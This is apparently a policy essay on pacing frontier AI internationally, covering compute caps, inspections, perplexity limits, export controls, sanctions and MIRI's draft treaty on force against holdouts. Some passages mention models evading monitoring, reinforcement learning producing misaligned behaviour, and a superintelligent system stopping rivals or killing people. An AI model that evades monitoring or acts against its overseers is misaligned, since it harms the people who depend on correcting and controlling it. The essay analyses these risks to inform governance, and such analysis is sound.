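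Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) makes a milder proposal, in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies in democracies would then agree to limit the rate of progress, and their governments would try to bring in authoritarian governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it.

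By November, Amodei wanted legislation that included speed limits (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The essay also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is in some tension with Anthropic's statement in June, although the objection might not apply to a temporary pause that China verifiably joined.

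### What inspectors would check

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no permission. The ban is strict enough that nobody could again train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could continue to use existing models.

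Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do very roughly 10^15 useful training operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of 16 would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A secret site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 in 12 days. The cap therefore works only if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are.

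To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues still reject tracking only new chips and letting the old ones become obsolete, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

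Inspectors would then have to check whether the chips were running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first. Tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips might later do some of this checking, but remote checks are immature, and a chip's owner could avoid some of them by not updating the chip's software.

None of this stops a state from breaking the agreement openly. The draft leaves chips in place so that people can keep using AI, so a state with large data centres could expel the inspectors and quickly start a banned run. If the chips and the factories were scrapped, starting one might take a decade or more, but this would cost much more. Scher and colleagues instead rely on other states to react in time with export controls and sanctions, and Article XII provides for stronger measures.

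Auditors inside companies could see things that counting chips would not reveal. Amodei wants evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests AI systems, to have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. In September, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and it has since started working with them.

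This might work well among American companies. It's harder between states, because China's government would have to trust an American evaluator or send its own people into Anthropic. The MIRI draft assumes that the United States and China would each want to verify compliance independently.

### Openness and military secrecy

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections open enough to reveal cheating may also reveal what an enemy needs for an attack. If inspectors can detect cheating without learning much else, a deal is possible. Otherwise states may go on arming, even though all would be better off with a deal. The worry is realistic, since US officials acknowledged in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying.

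Anthropic mentions the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that verification can succeed. American inspectors stationed outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk checked what left through the gate, so they could detect banned missiles without touring the production lines. Inspectors could check chips leaving a factory in the same way, but this wouldn't show how the chips were used afterwards. Unlike a missile, which has one purpose, a chip that leaves a factory legally can later train a banned model, run a chatbot or analyse satellite images for an army.

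Inspectors may need to look at the work itself to tell these uses apart, and they could then learn about algorithms, military projects or the model's weights. A complete register of a state's data centres would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information but think the risk is worth taking. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) expects states to refuse to open their advanced software and hardware to foreign inspectors.

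Chips that reported only whether they were training or running a model would reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy, since inspectors would learn little else. For now, reliable checks would require states to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. A government might accept that if it values a joint pause at 60 and a race at 20, but probably not if it regards its data centres as the core of its military power.

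### Why compute caps weaken

Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After four years, a training run at the 10^24 cap would match one that used 81 times as much compute at the start. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

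Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that training methods differ in how much capability they yield per unit of compute. Its main example is reasoning training, which teaches an existing model to work through problems at length. Two training runs of the same size can therefore differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

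The MIRI draft would deal with this by banning research that advances general AI. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them. Governments could also protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. But new ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and the research may soon need fewer people. In April, Anthropic published a demonstration in which AI agents ran a safety research project from hypotheses to results using about $18,000 of compute. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

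### The perplexity proposal

A limit on the capability of trained models would account for better algorithms as well as extra chips. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It is based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the pieces that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity.

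Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step, accepting that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. In the race model, that kind of information makes racers less careful.

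Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Their figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. At the old rate, developers would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss. At the new rate, they would reach it in under four months, so they would have to agree on the milestones quickly.

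On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but objected that loss captures only pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined capability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity, which rises and falls with loss, would have stopped the weaker model first.

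Kaplan also thinks a developer could very easily worsen a model's perplexity without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and some evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

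*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a company could game a limit on how low a model's perplexity may go. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could steal those algorithms, or a company could abandon the limit and catch up very fast.

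They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because it would buy time and give companies a standard to improve. Pachocki did not name a third party to adjudicate, and they would like the proposal much better with one and with limits on algorithmic research. The two companies also disagree less than the dispute suggests. Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness and asked for "other measurements", and Kaplan has now suggested some.

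A mix of these measures seems workable as a standard among companies with auditors inside them, but it would be much weaker between hostile states. An inspector can only measure a model that its developer admits to having, so governments would still have to find the chips. Testing a model's abilities also requires closer access to it than counting chips does.

### One holdout

A pause among several states is more fragile than one between two. A state that believes the 25% and 35% figures will stay in a pause only if it is at least 69% sure that nobody is racing. If each partner independently has a 90% chance of complying, the state can be 73% sure that three partners will all comply, but only 66% sure with four. It would therefore leave a pause with four partners, even though each one is quite reliable.

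Known holdouts can also set off a chain of departures. Suppose four states are pausing. State A will stay only while nobody races, B will tolerate one racer, C two and D three. The four can pause together indefinitely, but if a fifth state starts to race, A leaves and becomes the second racer, so B leaves, then C, then D. None of the four wanted the pause to end, and D would have stayed if any one of the others had.

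A holdout state with few chips and no frontier developer might need years to become a threat, and export controls could make that longer. If China or the United States refused to join, the others would have months, and the Internet Governance Project doubts that anyone could make so large a holdout comply. A hidden programme could have the same effect as an open one. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may end up weighing the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Suspicion alone might end the pause, and a false alarm could lead to an attack.

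A state that believed the 25% and 55% figures would not leave the pause. It could expect a payoff of −25 while the holdout raced and 60 if the holdout stopped, so it would be willing to pay a lot or apply considerable pressure to make the holdout stop.

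## Rewards and economic pressure on states that refuse

A coalition can persuade a holdout to join by rewarding it for pausing or penalizing it for racing. In the example with risks of 10% and 20%, a state expects 80 from racing alone and 60 from pausing with the others, so any reward or penalty worth more than 20 would change its choice. The holdout must also believe that the reward will keep coming, or that the penalty will stop once it complies.

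### Shared AI and chips

The gentlest incentive is to offer states that join the pause the best AI models still permitted and chips to run them on. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) lists this as an attraction of a moratorium, since the world could still enjoy the benefits of safe AI. The offer is most valuable to countries that can't build good models themselves. China would gain less from American models, because its own are only about six months behind, but it is short of chips, so access to them could still appeal to it.

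Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, would share far more. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader could end the race by giving its rival every new model. But the leader could secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the U.S. and Chinese governments to merge a leading company from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the new lab more computing power than anyone else has. Each country would get its own version of the lab's model and about half the compute for running it.

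That would remove much of the reason to race, though each government would still need inspectors to check that the other was not hiding a better lab. The equal split would also require the United States to give up about 42% of its compute if it had six times as much as China.

Sending chips to a new member also makes cheating easier, since the member could use them to train banned models. The coalition could deliver chips only to inspected data centres, or keep them at home and rent out access. Rented access is easy to cut off, which suits the supplier but leaves the customer dependent. China's government seems wary of that kind of dependence. In September 2025 its internet regulator once again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

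### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and security guarantees

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known agreement in which states accepted limits in return for access to technology. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear power, with help from states that already had it, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, as a precedent for banning superintelligence while keeping the benefits of safer AI open to everyone.

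Reactors alone probably didn't persuade the states most tempted by the bomb. South Korea had a weapons programme in the 1970s and was trying to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. It dropped the purchase in 1976 after the United States threatened to reconsider their alliance. The United States could reward South Korea for giving up the bomb by continuing to protect it, and could punish a refusal by withdrawing that protection.

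A security guarantee removes some of the fear that makes a state want a weapon, but only if the state trusts its protector. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Those promises, made in 1994, did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, and Russia broke its promise by invading. The United States could protect an ally that gave up frontier AI, but China's main fear is the United States. The closest substitute for a guarantee would be a believable American promise not to use AI against China, the kind of reassurance that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines.

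Civilian help can also end up in weapons. India used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada for its first nuclear test in 1974. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. AI chips would be at least as easy to divert. Rewards also only attract holdouts if they can't get them without joining, but in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India even though it had never signed the treaty.

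### Chip controls

Export controls exploit a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. A small holdout has almost no way around such controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that chip-producing states could withhold the best chips from any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". MIRI expects that a coalition that controlled the chips, the factories and access to cloud computing could make a halt work even if some states stayed out.

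The suppliers would have to act together, which has become harder. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers of access to chips. The Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025, although Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised keeping some version of the tiers and using chips as leverage. The administration has since bargained with countries one at a time. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), the United Arab Emirates obtained 500,000 advanced chips a year, while South Korea, which had been in the top tier, now faces demands to invest in American data centres. A coalition that wanted to reserve chips for its members would first have to undo deals like these.

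China is a much harder target, and American policy towards it has changed several times. The United States restricted advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next two years. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Bauerle Danzman recounts that it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales in August in exchange for 15% of the revenue, then in December approved sales of the stronger H200 in exchange for 25%.

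The rule of November 2026 tightened controls instead. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad, which the old controls allowed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

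Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how much difference the controls could make. The table gives American compute in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent US compute | 5 | 3 |
| Tighten controls and enforce them | 17 | 5 |

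If American compute is the same in each case, strict controls would leave China with about 29% of the compute it would otherwise have if its own chip production grows slowly, and 60% if it grows fast. Better algorithms could make up some of this loss. If they improve by a factor of three a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, they would offset the loss in about 13 months in the slow-growth case and in under six months in the fast-growth case.

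The effect on China's models has been smaller than the compute gap suggests. At the same rate, a sixfold gap should put China about 20 months behind, but its models trail by only about six months. The lag is smaller because Chinese developers learn from American work and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. So the controls have probably slowed China, but by less than their supporters hoped.

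Smuggling weakens export controls further. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, an advocacy paper, argues that documented smuggling profits far exceed the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls. In November the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that officials had delayed the listing for months.

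### Sanctions and wider trade cut-offs

Beyond chips, a coalition could freeze a holdout's foreign assets, bar its banks from dollar payments or stop buying its goods. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement lists sanctions and asset restrictions among the steps to try before force. These measures depend on the coalition's control of finance and the size of its markets. A target can reduce their effect by trading with countries that don't take part. After Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, Russia sold more oil to India and China and continued its war in Ukraine.

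China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals used in AI chips and data centres. It has about 90% of the world's capacity for refining them, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. When China restricted these exports in 2025, the United States made concessions. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes a truce on 30 October in which China paused its restrictions and the United States suspended a rule against selling to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the later loosening of chip controls to fear of disrupted trade.

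American data centres depend on Chinese parts too. In November 2026 Microsoft and other companies lobbied against a plan to ban new models of Chinese optical transceivers, which carry data between machines. Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026) presented this as a warning about the harm tighter restrictions would do, though Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with a strong interest in discouraging them.

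Breaking off most trade would hurt both countries far more. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, estimates that a sharp decoupling would cost the US economy over $1 trillion in sales over a decade (McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*). That is about $100 billion a year in an economy of around $30 trillion. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 25% would probably accept that loss, but one that regards AI as ordinary competition would not. China's leaders know which of these views the US government holds.

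### Goldstein and Salib's throttling proposal

By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib were proposing to combine a reward with a threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to seek a deal that binds both countries and be ready to throttle China's AI if China refuses. Chip controls are the obvious way to do that.

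The claim about second place fits China's record. China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, nearly three decades after its first nuclear test, and then joined as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for pacing while asking the US government to stop selling AI chips to China. China's commerce ministry said the essay proved that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

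China may care less about being first than this suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Even so, living with a six-month lag is easier than signing a treaty that makes the lag permanent.

A mutual deal would shrink the United States' lead over China. Under a common limit on capability, American companies would reach the limit first and wait there while Chinese companies caught up. The United States would then lead only in the number of chips, so it might be the first to reject a mutual deal.

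The United States can probably hurt China's AI development for the next few years, but its threat to do so will weaken if Chinese chip production grows fast. China also has to believe the threat, and Rhodium Group thinks the US government is unlikely to commit fully to strict controls, partly because it fears retaliation. If China's leaders thought their state's survival depended on AI, they might put up with almost any economic pain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

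China must also believe that the pressure will end if it complies. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it values a mutual pause at 60, racing freely at 70, racing while throttled at 40, and pausing while the throttling continues at 10. Without a threat, it races. Under a threat, pausing is worth 60*q* + 10(1 − *q*) to it, where *q* is the chance that the throttling stops, so it pauses only if *q* is above 60%. If better domestic chips raised the value of racing while throttled to 55, *q* would have to be above 90%. If the deal fixed China in second place, so that a mutual pause was worth only 35 to it, China would do better by racing while throttled, even if it trusted the United States completely.

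There are reasons to doubt that *q* is anywhere near 60%. The United States has relaxed its controls several times, so they are negotiable, but it did so for money and minerals, never in return for restraint on AI. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as protecting national security and didn't suggest that China could get it lifted by slowing down. Even a sincere president couldn't bind the next one. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. If China paused and the United States kept adding chips, China would become less and less able to punish a broken promise.

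Exchanging small steps might help. China could open one data centre to inspectors, the United States could license a fixed quantity of compute in return, and each could stop if the other did. Neither side would lose much from a single betrayal. But the process would be slow, so it would work only if superintelligence was still years away.

Critics think the controls have already made any deal harder to reach. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that they have blocked progress towards an international safety regime, since no such regime can work without China. He adds that Chinese companies built strong models anyway, and that the disruption has cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars. On this view, tighter controls would confirm that the United States wants to contain China. If China isn't yet racing, they might even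 start the race they were meant to prevent.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, drew the opposite conclusion from meetings in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he reports that his Chinese counterparts first complained about export controls and then asked to discuss managing risk. He says the first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing because the United States had no leverage. But the chip controls were already 19 months old, so a lack of leverage can't be the whole explanation.

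The events of November 2026 count somewhat against Triolo's view. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" against the new rule, with a deadline for a minerals deal approaching. Yet the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chip controls therefore don't prevent every agreement, but this one required China to give up very little, so it is poor evidence that pressure could produce a pause.

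### Pressure from middle powers

Other countries could also put pressure on states that refuse, including the United States. Alex Amadori and co-authors proposed in 2025 that middle powers form a coalition without waiting for either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would together raise the penalties from targeted sanctions to an embargo and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

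The agreement would take effect once its members made up at least 20% of each of the world's GDP and population, so that no country would have to provoke a superpower alone. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. Without India, the coalition would have to include about a third of the people living outside India, China and the United States, which would probably require dozens of governments to join.

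Middle powers control some important parts of the supply chain. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, suggests in *The Awareness Gap* that they could slow AI by withholding ASML's machines, though this might hurt the Dutch economy. Nearly 30% of ASML's sales go to China, according to Bauerle Danzman. A cut-off would not affect the chips companies already own, but it would make growth harder within a few years.

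The superpowers could retaliate long before then. In March 2026 Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain because it wouldn't let American forces use shared bases for strikes on Iran. Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad. Middle powers might also prefer to side with one of the superpowers. Forethought, a research group, advises democracies with influence over AI to help the United States beat China and bargain for a share of the gains. Each country that took this advice would make the coalition less attractive to the rest.

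Amadori and co-authors recognise that timing matters, because a superpower might accept years of isolation if it expected AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Their plan therefore has its best chance now, although fewer governments are frightened enough to join now than might be later.

### The oil embargo of 1941

Economic pressure can lead to war, even though it looks much safer. In late July 1941, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch East Indies followed. Roosevelt appears to have meant to let Japan keep buying some oil, but American officials refused to release money to pay for it. That ended the supply from the United States, where Japan had been buying roughly four-fifths of its oil.

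Osami Nagano, the chief of Japan's naval staff, told the emperor that the country had enough oil for about two years, or 18 months if it went to war. He thought that if there was going to be a war, Japan should start it soon. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in exchange for oil. The United States replied on 26 November by proposing that Japan withdraw from all of Indochina and from China, where it had been fighting since 1937. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

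The embargo was only one cause of the war. On 2 July, before the freeze, Japan's leaders had approved an advance to the south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. A weaker response might only have given them more time to prepare. But the embargo gave them a deadline, and they would not accept the terms for lifting it.

Chips keep working for years, so a chip embargo would not drain China's supplies the way the 1941 oil embargo drained Japan's. China also has nuclear weapons and a much larger economy than Japan had, and the American and Chinese governments both know how badly a war could end. These differences make it less likely that an embargo would lead to war, as it did in 1941. They matter less if China's leaders believe superintelligence is near, because a chip shortage could then leave China permanently behind within months.

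Taiwan would be the obvious target, as the East Indies were for Japan. Invading it probably wouldn't give China working chip factories, which need foreign machines, parts and engineers, but it could deprive the United States of them. The Cairo Review's essay warns that China might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence using chips made there. The danger would be greatest if the United States imposed a sudden, total embargo with no terms that China could accept. Limited controls with clear terms for lifting them would be safer, though they would give a determined holdout more time to build its own chips.

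## The argument for using force against a holdout

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It puts the chance above 75% and expects the deployment to threaten its safety or interests. The government can accept the deployment, negotiate limits on how the rival builds and uses the system, or threaten enough harm to delay or stop the project. Some writers on AI strategy call this choice the rival AI deployment problem.

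Acceptance avoids a fight but leaves the rival to decide how careful to be. States sometimes accept great losses of power. Britain let the United States overtake it, the Soviet Union broke up without a major war, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the four years when only Americans had atomic bombs. An agreement could settle which safety tests the system must pass and what its owner may use it for, but the rival would have to keep its word after becoming much stronger. Coercion appeals partly because a state can start it without the rival's consent, but it may end in a war that neither side wanted.

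### Why a weakening state may attack

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how two states can fight even if neither is mistaken about the other. Say a state has 50% of the bargaining power between itself and its rival, expects to have 10% once the rival has advanced AI, and would lose the equivalent of 20 points in a war. It does better by attacking now, which leaves it with 30 (50 − 20), than by waiting, which leaves it with 10.

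Both states would prefer a deal to war. The rival could promise the weakening state 40% for good and keep 60%, which is more than the 30% it would have after a war in which it, too, lost 20 points. But both states know in advance that nothing would make the rival keep that promise once it had its AI. The rival could also offer to concede everything until its AI is ready. If that period makes up a tenth of the future the weakening state cares about, the offer is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 to that state, which is still less than the 30 it expects from war.

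The result changes if the state is unsure what AI will do to the balance of power. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's AI cuts the state's share to 10%, and suppose the share otherwise stays at 50%. Waiting is worth 50 − 40*p*, so attacking is better than waiting only if *p* is above 50%. Attacking is never better if the war would do more than 40 points of damage, and a war between nuclear powers could easily do that.

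Pausing makes a state more tempted to use force against a holdout. A state that keeps developing its own AI might expect to slip only from 50% to 40%. That is less than what it would lose in a war, so it leaves its rival alone. If it has paused and expects to slip to 10%, the same war looks worthwhile. It also has a reason to attack soon, because the rival may use better AI to improve its defences.

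The pausing state could start training again, and a government that cares only about power should, because racing leaves it with 40 and fighting leaves it with 30. But a government that paused because it thinks racing could kill everyone can't restart without joining the race it fears. It has to accept the rival's project, make a deal or use force. The governments that most sincerely believe in the danger may therefore be the most tempted to attack.

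### Yudkowsky's proposal

The safety argument for force depends on five claims:

1. A single project, anywhere in the world, could kill everyone.
2. Nobody can persuade the holdout to stop.
3. Other states can find the project in time.
4. An attack would stop it.
5. The attack would add less risk of war than the AI risk it removed.

If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The fourth claim depends largely on what past attacks on weapons programmes achieved, and the fifth on how likely a strike is to escalate.

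The best-known version of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *TIME* on 29 March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or armies. They would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement was building a large chip cluster, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

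Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes or for violence by individuals, but Yudkowsky later clarified that he meant neither. In his proposal, states would carry out the airstrikes with conventional weapons, to enforce an international agreement whose terms everyone knew beforehand. The nuclear risk arises because the threat would have to apply even to a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

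These clarifications matter, but Yudkowsky would still accept some chance of nuclear war, which is the most controversial part of his position. He would accept it because he expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might reasonably refuse to take the same risk.

### What Article XII would allow

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement puts a similar idea into treaty language. Article XII allows a member state to take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is carrying out banned work aimed at superintelligence, or imminently intends to. The actions Scher and colleagues list include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

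Article XII also covers states that never signed and states that have left. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If it later works towards superintelligence, the treaty allows the remaining members to attack it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members no such power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and no coalition of its members bombed them for doing so.

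Members are supposed to use force only as a last resort, after trying other measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft doesn't specify how many of these they must try or for how long, and it makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception might cover most of the cases that matter, since sanctions can take years to work and a training run can take weeks.

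Any attack must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker has to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and may not use the attack to seize territory or resources or to overthrow a government. It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the banned work has ended, the target surrenders or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate, but a holdout outside the agreement, which is the state most likely to be attacked, makes no such promise.

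The biggest weakness is that one member can attack on its own judgement, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. Inspecting a suspected site requires the council's unanimous approval beforehand, so a member would need more permission to inspect a data centre than to bomb it. Because the council would at first consist of the United States and China, one of them might often be reviewing its own attack. An earlier version on the website of If Anyone Builds It required the council to report its findings to a conference of all members, but the later draft dropped this requirement.

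Scher and colleagues hope the council could settle disputes quickly enough for members to wait for its ruling. They recognise that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security. They wrote the threat of force into the draft because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and because spelling it out let them set limits on it. The second reason is fair, since governments afraid of superintelligence would consider attacking whether or not a treaty mentioned it.

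The draft says that self-defence may require "pre-emptive" action, a term that usually means attacking to stop an imminent threat. Bombing a data centre years before it could produce superintelligence would be a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a danger that may arise later and is much harder to justify in law.

### Why MIRI would not leave outsiders alone

In 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team explained why a coalition could not ignore states outside it. A holdout can weaken a pause long before it builds superintelligence. Members might secretly move research there, and a few emigrating scientists could greatly help its programme. The holdout's companies could also undercut those that have to pay for safety measures, which would give companies elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining. Small states might stay out because monitoring the holdouts costs too much.

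The most dangerous case is a state that races to build superintelligence because it thinks it can finish before anyone can stop it. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project. But if they had their own chips and weren't sure the sabotage would work, they might abandon the pause and join the race. An unreliable threat of force could therefore fail to stop the holdout and also cause the other members to leave the pause.

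MIRI proposes responding with the escalating measures in Article XII. Researchers doing forbidden work would also risk arrest, even if they moved to a country outside the agreement.

MIRI's plan depends heavily on the United States and China being on the same side. If they were, they could deny an outside state new chips while its old ones wore out, so the coalition would rarely need force. If one of them were the holdout, attacking it could start a nuclear war.

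### One project anywhere

MIRI argues that a single careless project could kill everyone, however cautious other developers are. A model's goals come from training rather than being written in by its developers, and nobody can reliably read or correct them. A system far more capable than humans might want to stop people from building competitors to it, and it would be able to. It might also kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

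Many experts think a catastrophe is possible. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei at 10–25%. But these are personal judgements about AI in general, and someone deciding whether to attack needs to know the risk from one project.

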